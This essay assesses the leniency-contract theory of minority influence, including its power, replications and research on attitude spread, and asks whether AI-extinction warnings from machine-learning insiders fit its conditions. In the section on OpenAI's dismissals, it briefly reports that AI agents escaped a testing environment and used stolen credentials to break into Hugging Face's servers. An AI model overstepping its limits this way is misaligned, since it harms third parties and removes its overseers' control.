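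On this view, the effect depends on people being unable or unwilling to agree openly, and leniency towards a minority would be only one reason for that. A version of the gay soldiers experiment could test this by giving students a reason not to side openly with a majority, for example by telling them that the majority had formed its opinion from a misleading news report. If the students' attitudes to gun control still shifted while their attitudes to gay soldiers did not, the pattern would not depend on the source being a minority or on anyone being lenient.

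## How well has the evidence held up?

The leniency contract and most of its rivals are meant to explain the same pattern, in which a related attitude changes and the focal attitude does not. Researchers can show that the related attitude changed by comparing people who read a message with people who didn't. Showing that the focal attitude did not change takes a much larger study, because researchers have to rule out even a modest shift.

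The broadest evidence comes from a 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and four colleagues, which statistically combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence, according to a 1996 paper by Wood and colleagues. It appeared before Crano and Alvaro's experiments, so it draws on other researchers' data.

In Wood's meta-analysis, minorities had about as much influence on public answers as on private ones. They had less influence on direct measures, which ask about the issue the minority raised, than on indirect ones, such as questions about a loosely related issue. Wood and her co-authors concluded that people resist on direct measures because they would know, even if no one else did, that they had sided with a deviant minority.

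This counts against the idea that people agree with minorities in private and hide it in public. Butera and colleagues summarize the meta-analysis as showing more hidden than open influence, but they count both private and indirect answers as hidden. Only the indirect answers matter for the leniency contract, and those results support it.

But the meta-analysis supports a weaker claim than Crano and Alvaro's. If minorities typically shifted the focal attitude by 0.1 standard deviations and a related one by 0.3 (invented figures), their influence would be smaller on direct measures, as Wood reports, but the focal attitude would still have changed. The average also covers minorities of every kind, including the deviant social groups that showed the widest gap between direct and indirect influence. Many of those groups would be outsiders to their audience, and on Crano and Alvaro's account outsiders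 get no leniency.

### What other teams found

Some later experiments found indirect influence, but only under particular conditions. In De Dreu and De Vries's 1993 study of a university admission exam, the minority's advantage on the related issue appeared only when students had to divide points between its position and their own, which people do not normally do when they hear an unpopular opinion. When students instead rated the two positions separately, the strength of the arguments affected their views of the exam more when a majority made them, which suggests that they examined the majority's arguments more closely.

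Mucchi Faina and Pagliaro's 2008 study of a final exam came closer to the full pattern, since students who listed both good and bad things changed their views only on the related measures. However, all the students considered the same minority, and the difference came from what the researchers asked them to write, so the study can't show that belonging to the audience's group matters. The link between the issues was also obvious, because the exam and the related measures would all have made the students' courses harder.

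*No guts, no glory* (Baron, 2006), which studied juries, did vary group membership. Participants received a transcript in which four jurors argued for conviction and two for acquittal. The two dissenters were more persuasive when the transcript showed them being harassed, on both obvious and subtle measures of influence. In the second of the paper's two studies, it made almost no difference whether the dissenters were from the participants' own group.

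Crano and Alvaro could reply that guilt is a question of fact, where they expect outsiders to be at less of a disadvantage. But the harassment result is also hard to fit into their account. Other people did the harassing, so the participants themselves could still have been lenient, but the dissenters gained influence when they were visibly treated with hostility. In some cases this happened only when their arguments were weak, which suggests that participants were responding more to the dissenters' courage than to their arguments.

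Findings conflict even on whether majorities or minorities have more indirect influence. Papastamou, Prodromitis and Gardikiotis (2024) review these results in *Towards an integration of different approaches to social influence*. Contrary to the early pattern, Maass and Clark found in 1986 that majorities had more influence on both direct and indirect measures. In 1992, Trost, Maass and Kenrick found that majorities had more influence when the topic mattered a great deal to participants personally, and minorities had more when it mattered little.

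The setting may explain some of the disagreement. In most of these studies, people read a message alone and then fill in a questionnaire. Prislin points out that in groups that have to discuss an issue and reach a joint decision, minorities have often changed people's stated opinions on the issue they argued about. A surgeon who has to agree on a policy with a dissenting colleague may therefore respond differently from a student who reads about an anonymous minority on campus.

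### How small were the founding experiments?

The size of a study limits which effects it can detect. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning that if the effect is real, the study has an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. When they compare two equal groups, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly:

*detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ people per group)*

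The answer is in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin a study needs to reach that threshold 80 percent of the time.

If Alvaro and Crano divided participants equally among the three sources, each source had 74 readers in the first 1997 experiment and 26 in the second. The detectable differences are then 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 74) = 0.46 and 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 26) = 0.78 standard deviations. An effect of 0.78 is large, since it would put the average reader of one message above about 78 percent of the readers of the other.

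The table also gives each experiment's chance of detecting a smaller effect of 0.3. For comparison, it includes the later German study by Bohner and colleagues, which had about 60 people in each group.

| Experiment | People per group | Detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay soldiers message (1997) | 74, if equal | 0.46 | 45% |
| Gun control message (1997) | 26, if equal | 0.78 | 19% |
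| Basic income message (2020) | About 60 | 0.51 | 37% |

If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, the chance of both 1997 experiments finding it would be only about one in twelve (0.45 × 0.19 = 0.09). Both reported an effect, so either the true effect is much larger, Alvaro and Crano were lucky, or something else helped produce the results. With groups of 26, a difference must reach about 0.55 standard deviations to be significant, so small studies that find an effect often overestimate its size.

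These figures are for a study that compares attitudes only after the message. A study that also measures attitudes beforehand can detect smaller effects. If the two measurements correlated at 0.7, the smallest detectable effects would fall to about 0.33 and 0.56.

Small groups also make it hard to confirm the model's prediction that the focal attitude will barely change. Suppose the average attitude to the ban on gay soldiers was the same in two groups of 74. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −0.32 to +0.32 standard deviations. With groups of 26, it would run from −0.54 to +0.54. So although Alvaro and Crano found no significant direct influence, the message might still have moved the focal attitude by a third of a standard deviation. If the message had no effect, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance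 of ruling out a shift as large as 0.2 standard deviations.

Alvaro and Crano also worked before psychologists began to preregister experiments, which means publicly recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Preregistration matters here because indirect change could appear on many issues. If a researcher measures four independent attitudes and reports whichever one changed, the chance of finding at least one false effect is about 19 percent at the usual 5 percent significance threshold (1 − 0.95⁴). There is no sign that Alvaro and Crano did this. They used a preliminary study to choose related issues, and swapping the two issues in the second experiment left them less freedom to pick a convenient result. But readers can't check which other comparisons they considered.

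The participants were also students, and the group they shared with the dissenter was their university. Students can usually ignore a dissenting minority on campus without consequences. Members of a profession may depend on one another for referrals, promotion or help in an emergency, which could make them either more polite to a dissenter or much less polite.

### Measures that mislead

Research on minority influence has had trouble with indirect measures before. Moscovici and Personnaz's afterimage experiments seemed to show that a minority could change what people saw. People briefly see a yellow-orange afterimage after looking at blue, and one closer to red-purple after looking at green. Moscovici and Personnaz reasoned that people who had really come to see a blue slide as greener would report a redder afterimage. They found this when a confederate who called the slide green supposedly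 represented a minority, but not when the confederate supposedly represented a majority.

According to Butera and colleagues, two replications appeared in the same journal issue in 1980. Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift with majorities as well as minorities. Sorrentino, King and Leo, who tested only minority influence, found the shift only among participants suspicious of the experiment.

Robin Martin later found a likely explanation. The original "blue" slide let through a lot of green light. If a strange answer made people look harder at the slide, they might notice more of the green, whoever gave the answer. Martin predicted that the afterimages would shift the other way with a pure blue slide, and in 1995 he found that they did, whether the answer came from a majority or a minority. In five more studies, published in 1998, he found the original shift with both majorities and minorities,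 and it was stronger among suspicious participants. In some of those studies, the reported colours also drifted in the same direction as participants repeated the task.

The afterimage measure picked up a change, but the cause was closer attention to an impure slide. The same could happen with attitudes. If answers about gun control differ, something about the message affected them, but the cause may not have been leniency towards an in-group minority.

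One possible cause is how psychologists measure counterarguing. They often ask people to write down their thoughts about a message before giving their attitudes. Papastamou and colleagues tested whether this task affects the result. They gave 156 supporters of voluntary euthanasia a message against it, attributed to either 82 or 18 percent of a survey sample. Half the participants listed their thoughts. The focal issue was euthanasia, and the related one was a right to suicide. In the table, higher scores on the seven-point scale mean more agreement with the message's side.

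| | Euthanasia (focal) | Right to suicide (related) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not list thoughts | 3.73 | 3.77 |
| Listed thoughts | 2.75 | 4.46 |

Listing thoughts reduced agreement on the focal issue and increased it on the related one, which is close to the pattern the leniency contract predicts. Perhaps writing down objections strengthened people's defence of their view on euthanasia, while thinking about the subject for longer made them more doubtful about suicide. Alvaro and Crano also measured counterarguing, and if their students listed thoughts before giving their attitudes, the task may have helped produce the pattern. But it could not easily explain why the in-group minority did better than the other sources, because everyone presumably did the same task.

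Participants were much less favourable to a right to suicide than to euthanasia before they read anything, so the gap between 2.75 and 4.46 in the table does not measure how much more the related attitude moved. The comparison between people who did and did not list thoughts is sounder, because the researchers assigned them at random, but the difference on the related issue only just reached significance. Minorities had slightly more indirect influence than majorities (4.40 against 3.83), but that difference fell just short of significance.

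### The closest replication

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 1997 experiments, with the same issues and a similar group of students. Bohner and colleagues came closest with their basic income experiment at Bielefeld University in Germany. Two thirds of the participants read five strong arguments against a basic income, attributed to either 80 percent or 20 percent of Bielefeld students. The rest read only a neutral description of basic income.

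Participants then rated basic income from −100 to +100. The average was +25 in the control group, −9 for those who had read the majority's arguments and −6 for those who had read the minority's. The minority moved the focal attitude by about half a standard deviation, almost as much as the majority. None of the four related attitudes changed reliably. Alvaro and Crano had found the opposite on both counts.

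About 29 percent of those who read the arguments could not correctly recall whether a majority or a minority had made them, which would have weakened any difference between the effects of the two sources. But when Bohner and colleagues left these people out, the minority's effect on the focal attitude was still significant.

Bohner and colleagues suggest that German students may care less about belonging to their university than American students do, and so have less reason to avoid siding with a campus minority, but they did not measure this. The students may also have had no firm view to defend. In a pilot study, people rated the introduction of a basic income at 5.5 on average on a nine-point scale, barely above the middle. The leniency contract applies to established attitudes, and a weak attitude might well change directly. The experiment is therefore evidence that a good case from an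 in-group minority does not always produce the effect, but it is weaker evidence against the model when people value the group and hold established attitudes.

### Looking for change that skips the focal issue

Bohner and colleagues ran this experiment as part of a larger research programme on what they call lateral attitude change. In 2015 Tina Glaser, Bohner and colleagues distinguished two forms: generalization, in which the focal attitude changes and related attitudes change with it, and displacement, in which only the related attitudes change. The indirect change that Crano and Alvaro describe is displacement.

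The leniency contract doesn't explain why refusing to agree would protect the focal attitude but not the related one. Their theory offers an explanation by separating automatic reactions from considered judgements. Suppose a surgeon hears a colleague criticize an operation. His automatic reaction to the operation becomes a little more negative, and this spreads to related things, so second opinions begin to seem more appealing. On reflection, he rejects the change in his view of the operation, perhaps because he doesn't want to side with the critic. That reason doesn't apply to second opinions, so he keeps his more favourable view of them.

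Researchers have struggled to get people to reject the focal change. In three experiments with 471 participants, Linne, Bohner and colleagues showed people good and bad ratings of products and told some of them not to trust the information. These participants still changed their attitudes to the products and to similar ones. The warning weakened the spread to similar products but did not produce displacement.

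Linne, Glaser and Bohner (2024) tried a more blatant form of influence. They asked 124 students to grade an essay of moderate quality, told them that a professor had given it either an excellent or a very poor grade, and let them grade it again. The students then graded a second essay. The researchers expected the students to reject the professor's extreme grade for the first essay but to be influenced by it when they graded the second. Instead, the professor's grade affected the students' grades for both essays.

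The expected pattern did appear in a subgroup, the 65 students who gave the first essay exactly the same grade both times. Among them, those who had heard about the excellent grade marked the second essay about half a grade point better than those who had heard about the poor one (1.88 against 2.37, where 1 is the best grade), a difference of 0.73 standard deviations.

This is the most encouraging recent result for displacement, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers selected these students because they had not changed their first grade, which partly explains the lack of focal change. Students may also have repeated that grade to avoid looking easily swayed, and they had no earlier grade to repeat for the second essay. The professor's grade may also have changed students' idea of what a good mark is, without changing what they thought of either essay. Steele and Ostrom proposed a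 similar explanation in 1974, after people who had learned of a judge's harsh sentence in one criminal case gave a harsher sentence in another. Linne and colleagues themselves call support for displacement "scarce".

### Does changing one opinion change others?

Political scientists have studied the more basic question of whether a change in one political opinion leads to changes in others, an effect they call dynamic constraint. Static constraint means only that opinions tend to go together, so knowing a person's view on taxes helps you guess their view on health care. Alvaro and Crano looked for static constraint in their preliminary study. The leniency contract depends on something closer to dynamic constraint, because pressure on one attitude has to change another.

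Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, ran an experiment with more than 7,700 Americans in three samples. One was an "elite" sample of people such as congressional staff, journalists and political professionals. Participants read either nothing or one of four newspaper opinion pieces arguing for libertarian policies on transport, taxes, veterans' health care or banking. Everyone then answered four questions on each issue. The table shows the shifts in standard deviations.

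| Sample | Participants | Shift on the issue they read about | Shift on the other three issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers (MTurk) | 3,001 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Online survey panel (Lucid) | 2,524 | 0.245 | −0.02 |

The opinion pieces changed people's views on the issues they discussed, but on almost no others. Of 144 estimated effects on other issues, nine were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. None of the nine remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Follow-up surveys ten days and a month later found no delayed effects on other issues either.

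*Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article, puts the average effect on other issues at −1.7 percent of the effect on the issue people had read about, with a confidence interval from −8 to 6 percent. The average link between attitudes in this experiment is therefore unlikely to have been stronger than 0.06, compared with the invented 0.4 in the earlier example about the surgeons.

The elite result is especially relevant to how Alvaro and Crano chose their issues. Answers on different issues correlated at 0.22 on average among the elites, compared with 0.06 among the online workers, but changing an elite participant's mind on one issue did not change their views on the others. Attitudes can evidently correlate across people without influencing each other within a person.

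Coppock and Green did not test the leniency contract. Their participants read newspaper articles, not messages from an in-group minority, and changed their minds about the issues the articles covered. The four issues shared a general distrust of government, but nobody had selected them because attitudes toward them were closely related. Still, if pressure on one attitude readily spreads to related ones, arguments strong enough to change the focal attitude should have had some effect on the others. The articles shifted opinion on their own subjects by only 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, whereas in a simple comparison of two groups, Alvaro and Crano's second experiment would have needed a shift of about 0.55 on a subject that the message never mentioned.

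In another experiment, Coppock and Green asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. Some participants were asked only about employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". That wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 in a replication, but did not reliably change answers to four related questions, such as whether officials with religious objections could refuse marriage licences to same-sex couples. This is weaker evidence than the opinion pieces provide, because the extra words changed the question and participants may have been giving their existing view of a different case.

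Coppock and Green also found that people could be chided into expressing more consistent views. Some participants wanted both a smaller government and more social spending. When prompted to be consistent, those who preferred smaller government wanted slightly less spending, by about 0.15 to 0.17 scale points. People may often need someone else to point out that their views clash, whereas cognitive rebalancing is supposed to happen without anyone's help.

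Attitude change sometimes spreads between closely related issues. Coppock and Green mention a 2016 study by Broockman and Kalla, in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also affected people's opinions on gay rights. Bohner and colleagues cite research that found a similar spread between recycling and climate change, but none between climate change and gun control.

The most systematic evidence of this kind comes from Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They used a first survey to map how Americans' attitudes were connected, and preregistered predictions of which attitudes would change and by how much. In two experiments with about 3,000 people each, they changed attitudes to banking and to either terrorism or crime. Other attitudes changed too, and those closer to the target on the map typically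 changed more.

This supports the part of the leniency contract that treats attitudes as a network, and suggests that Alvaro and Crano were right to choose neighbouring issues. But the other attitudes generally changed along with the targeted one, and a statistical analysis suggested that they changed because it did. This is ordinary generalization, which doesn't support the idea that a related attitude will change when the targeted one stays the same.

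Pointing out a link between two issues does not always help change spread from one to the other either. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,414 Americans received facts about income inequality and social mobility, some with cues that the two issues were linked. The facts had a large effect on the beliefs they concerned but none on more peripheral beliefs, with or without the cues.

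The published studies may make this kind of spread look more common than it is. In *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, Keskintürk (2025) describes dynamic constraint as "regularly tested, and rarely found", and adds that almost everyone who looks for it leaves the results unpublished. If researchers in the 1980s and 1990s also left failed tests of minority influence unpublished, the meta-analysis would have overestimated indirect change, because it could only include results that researchers had made available.

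## Do AI risk warnings from machine learning insiders meet the model's conditions?

Even if indirect change is rarer than the founding experiments suggested, it might still occur under the right conditions, and AI warnings seem at first likely to meet them. The hypothesis is that when an ML insider (someone who does or has done machine learning research or engineering) warns that AI could cause human extinction, the audience still thinks extinction very unlikely but becomes more supportive of regulating AI. For example, an engineer might put the chance of extinction at 2 percent both before and after hearing the warning, but move from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale of support for licensing new AI models. The focal attitude here is the belief about how likely extinction is, and the related attitude is support for regulation.

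In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic reached a very large audience. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a company builds its basic model. In the post, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

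Two audiences heard this, other ML researchers and the general public, and the model's conditions apply to them differently.

### Is the speaker one of the group?

Other researchers would probably see Coxon as one of them. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers. Those in universities, companies and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI.

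But the field is also divided. More than three quarters of those researchers worked in universities or research organizations, and a majority of the whole sample thought the technology industry had too much influence over which AI research gets done. A university researcher could easily see Anthropic's staff as people from a rich company with its own agenda. Inside a company, engineers may see the alignment team as a separate camp. If so, they would see Coxon, who helped build the models, as more of an insider than Hubinger, whose job is to study the danger.

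To most of the public, an ML insider is an outside expert. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to ordinary people. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, found that nobody outside AI safety circles understood the field's vocabulary, and had more success telling strangers in bars and airports that "we might all die". He may share a nationality or a home town with those strangers, and a speaker could emphasize that, but people listen to him on this subject because he has worked on AI and they haven't.

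Some campaigners have turned to speakers who belong to the audience's group. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for people who already made videos on subjects such as romance novels and climate change. The fellowship required that 60 percent of their posts in those weeks concern AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. Followers may well give a familiar creator the lenient hearing that the model describes, but the creator isn't an ML insider, so this would be a different hypothesis.

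### How unusual is the alarmed view?

The model also requires the speaker to hold a minority view. Whether alarm about extinction is a minority view among AI researchers depends on how they are asked.

The most often quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Half of the answers were therefore 5 percent or lower, and the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent.

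Grace and colleagues also report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Hubinger puts the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, which is a stronger claim because it has a deadline. But in 2023, many researchers saw at least a one in ten chance of disaster at some point.

In April 2026 Nature used a much lower figure, 3 percent, in an article by Elizabeth Gibney about warnings of AI doom, as Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) notes. The figure comes from a preprint that O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026, but they had collected the answers in June and July 2024, nearly two years before Nature used it.

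It also measures only what researchers worry about most, which is narrower than the headline suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. They put 3.4 percent of the answers under existential risk, compared with 10.6 percent under malicious use and 8.8 percent under misinformation. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction, but is certain that AI will spread falsehoods, might name falsehoods. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. If you add the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment, the total is at most 12 percent, since one answer could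 count under several headings.

Each survey has weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they could foresee the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, acknowledges in its *FAQ* that answers change with the wording and says this is why the survey uses several wordings. The 2024 survey was sent to 99,516 people, and only about 4 percent of them are in the final data.

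Newer evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the estimates of 241 AI models with those of human researchers, but it still takes the human estimates from the 2023 survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but such an outcome could be a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

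Alarm about AI may not be a dissenting view at the leading companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Amodei had also told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". A new engineer at Anthropic who hears Hubinger's warning is therefore hearing a senior colleague agree with the chief executive. Under the model, that would be closer to majority influence, and the dissenter at Anthropic might be someone who thinks the danger is negligible.

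The alarmed view was already common among the public by 2023. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from that year in which 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. But people may not think about it much. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.

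The model also requires that the audience already have a view for the message to contradict. Axios writes that millions of people learned only through Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Many of them were presumably forming an opinion for the first time, and Alvaro and Crano say their usual rules don't apply in that case.

### What does the audience stand to lose?

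Under the leniency contract, group members stop being lenient when a message threatens the group. A warning about extinction implies that ML researchers' life's work may contribute to it, and an engineer who stayed at Anthropic could reasonably take Coxon's post as an accusation. The obvious remedies also threaten jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed banning superintelligence, which several AI companies are trying to build. When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, so any employee with shares had a large financial stake in its future.

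This doesn't apply equally to everyone in the field. A university researcher who uses machine learning to read medical scans would lose little if governments restricted the most advanced models. That researcher is a better candidate to respond leniently than an engineer at a leading company, but is less likely to see an engineer who warns about AI risk as a close colleague.

The wording of a warning matters too. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to slow AI development in case society needs them, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. More than a thousand people at the companies concerned signed it, so they evidently didn't see this limited request as an intolerable threat.

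The public record contains many objections to the warnings and much abuse of the speakers, whereas lenient listeners would be expected to offer little of either. According to Axios, many people treated Hubinger's reply as either a public relations disaster or calculated "fear marketing". Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call AI safety advocates "doomers", The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven answered the 2023 survey but later regretted it, telling Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey promoted "baseless speculation about human extinction". Even Amodei, in a January 2026 essay that warned of real danger, criticized "doomerism" for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

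Outspoken critics may not represent how most colleagues react, because nobody records the reaction of a researcher who reads a warning politely and says nothing. So far, though, we can only suppose that most colleagues react this way.

A warning about extinction is frightening, but it doesn't threaten the public as a group in Alvaro and Crano's sense, because it gives people no reason to fall out with one another. Most people also don't earn their living by building AI, and Axios notes that Americans were already turning against it over jobs, power bills and data centres. Fear might still reduce a lone dissenter's influence. In Alvaro and Crano's third experiment, people whose group was under threat followed its majority on the issue the message addressed, and a frightened public might do the same.

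### The dismissals at OpenAI

News emerged in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The company and the three disagree about why. If they were dismissed for raising concerns, a leading AI company withdrew whatever tolerance it had shown its dissenters.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of the three fired employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

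The three researchers give different accounts of why they were dismissed. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a joint letter, the three denied leaking information and said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

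OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct and violations of its rules on sensitive information. It has not said publicly what information it says the three researchers mishandled. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) describes an internal memo that praised the researchers' work, agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied any retaliation: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." All three had posted in September about safety concerns or in favour of slowing AI development, but that alone doesn't show why they lost their jobs. No outside review has tested either account.

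The episode is therefore weak evidence about leniency. It also concerns managers' decisions, whereas the model is about how ordinary group members respond to a dissenter. The other engineers at OpenAI may have listened to the three politely. The dismissals could still affect persistence, which in-group minorities seem to need. If the letter is right that staff are now afraid to speak, fewer will keep repeating an unpopular warning at work.

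Those who leave can keep warning about AI risk, as Coxon did. Other researchers still see them as ML insiders, but their former colleagues may come to see them as outsiders with a grievance.

### A forecast that nobody can check

Alvaro and Crano expect outsiders to be unpersuasive on matters of opinion and more persuasive on matters of fact. Whether AI will kill everyone is a factual question, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The chance of extinction is therefore hard to classify, and a listener can treat "10 percent" as an expert's estimate or as an expression of the expert's gloom.

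Axios explains that inside a laboratory, that number can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology. People outside compare it with the risks they accept from planes or medicines, where a one in ten chance of disaster would be intolerable.

The predicted pattern, in which people reject the warning about extinction but shift their views on regulation, requires a dissenter from their own group. To the public, machine learning experts are outsiders, so this condition isn't met. If people treat extinction as a factual question, an outside expert may persuade them of the danger itself, which is focal change. If they treat it as a matter of opinion, they can dismiss the expert as someone with strange preoccupations, and on Alvaro and Crano's account their views don't change on either issue.

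When the risk is treated as a fact, fellow researchers may think they can judge it for themselves, since they learned from the same papers as the speaker. But staff at the leading companies work with models that nobody outside has seen, and the three dismissed researchers wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". A university researcher who believes that has a reason to directly change their mind about the danger, without needing to be lenient.

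### Does anyone leave regulation out?

The hardest condition to meet is that the related issue goes unmentioned, because insiders who warn about AI usually say what they want done about it.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign organization, called for a six-month pause in AI development. About 60 percent of people in one poll supported it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention laws, but it is hard to agree that this risk should be a global priority alongside nuclear war without also thinking that governments should act on it.

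*Pacing the Frontier* goes further and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported this as a call for the government to slow AI down, which made the policy even more prominent. The statement itself never mentions extinction. For its readers, government policy is the focal issue and extinction is the related one, so the leniency contract would predict that people would reject the policy but become more worried about extinction, which is the reverse of the hypothesis.

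In his essays, Amodei also proposes remedies for the dangers he describes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, judged the January essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

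| Warning | What it asks for | Is regulation left unmentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk | Not named, but strongly implied |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government help to develop ways of slowing AI | No, but extinction is |
| Hubinger's reply, September 2026 | Nothing, in the remarks that Axios quotes | Yes, until news coverage added it |

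Hubinger's reply comes closest to meeting the model's conditions, because he stated how likely he thought extinction was and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. But many people came across his words in news stories that also covered Sanders's proposed ban, so the warning was less clearly separated from a policy than it could be in an experiment.

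Even a warning that didn't mention regulation would differ from the message about gay soldiers, because the link between extinction and regulation is obvious. A reader could therefore come to favour regulation more through ordinary reasoning, without thinking extinction any more or less likely. For example, someone might always have put the risk at 5 percent without thinking about what that means. After reading the comparison with aeroplanes, they might still say 5 percent but decide that this is far too high to leave to the companies. This would match the pattern in the hypothesis even though leniency played no part.

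The 2023 survey suggests that many researchers already think this way. Half of respondents put the risk at 5 percent or lower, yet respondents broadly agreed that the field should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. They disagreed on whether AI should progress faster or slower. Public support for regulation is also high, and where most people already favour it, a warning has less room to raise support.

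A warning could even reduce support for regulation. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. A reader might conclude that their own side should control anything so powerful. Others may suspect a commercial motive behind the warning, since opponents of regulation say it would favour Anthropic.

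### Would it be candid?

Suppose the hypothesis were true and an ML insider knew it. She could talk about extinction to people she expects to disbelieve her, say nothing about regulation, and count on them to become more favourable to regulation anyway. Whether that would be honest depends partly on what she believes. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Someone who believes that, and says it because she thinks people should know, isn't deceiving anyone, even if she also changes their views on regulation.

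It is different if she chooses the message for its side effects. Her listeners would think they were only considering and rejecting a claim about extinction, while their politeness affected their view of a policy that she wanted and had kept quiet about. In Alvaro and Crano's account, people don't control this process and may not know it is happening, so her listeners would have no chance to raise what might be good objections, for example that a licensing law would entrench the largest companies, perhaps including her employer.

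Campaigners can also hide their worst fears. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, videos that AI safety groups pay for don't always include the groups' direst forecasts, and some focus on how fast AI is improving or on odd behaviour by existing systems. A viewer may come to support regulation without learning that the sponsor's main concern is extinction. The viewer would probably want to know that, though there is nothing wrong with discussing one danger at a time.

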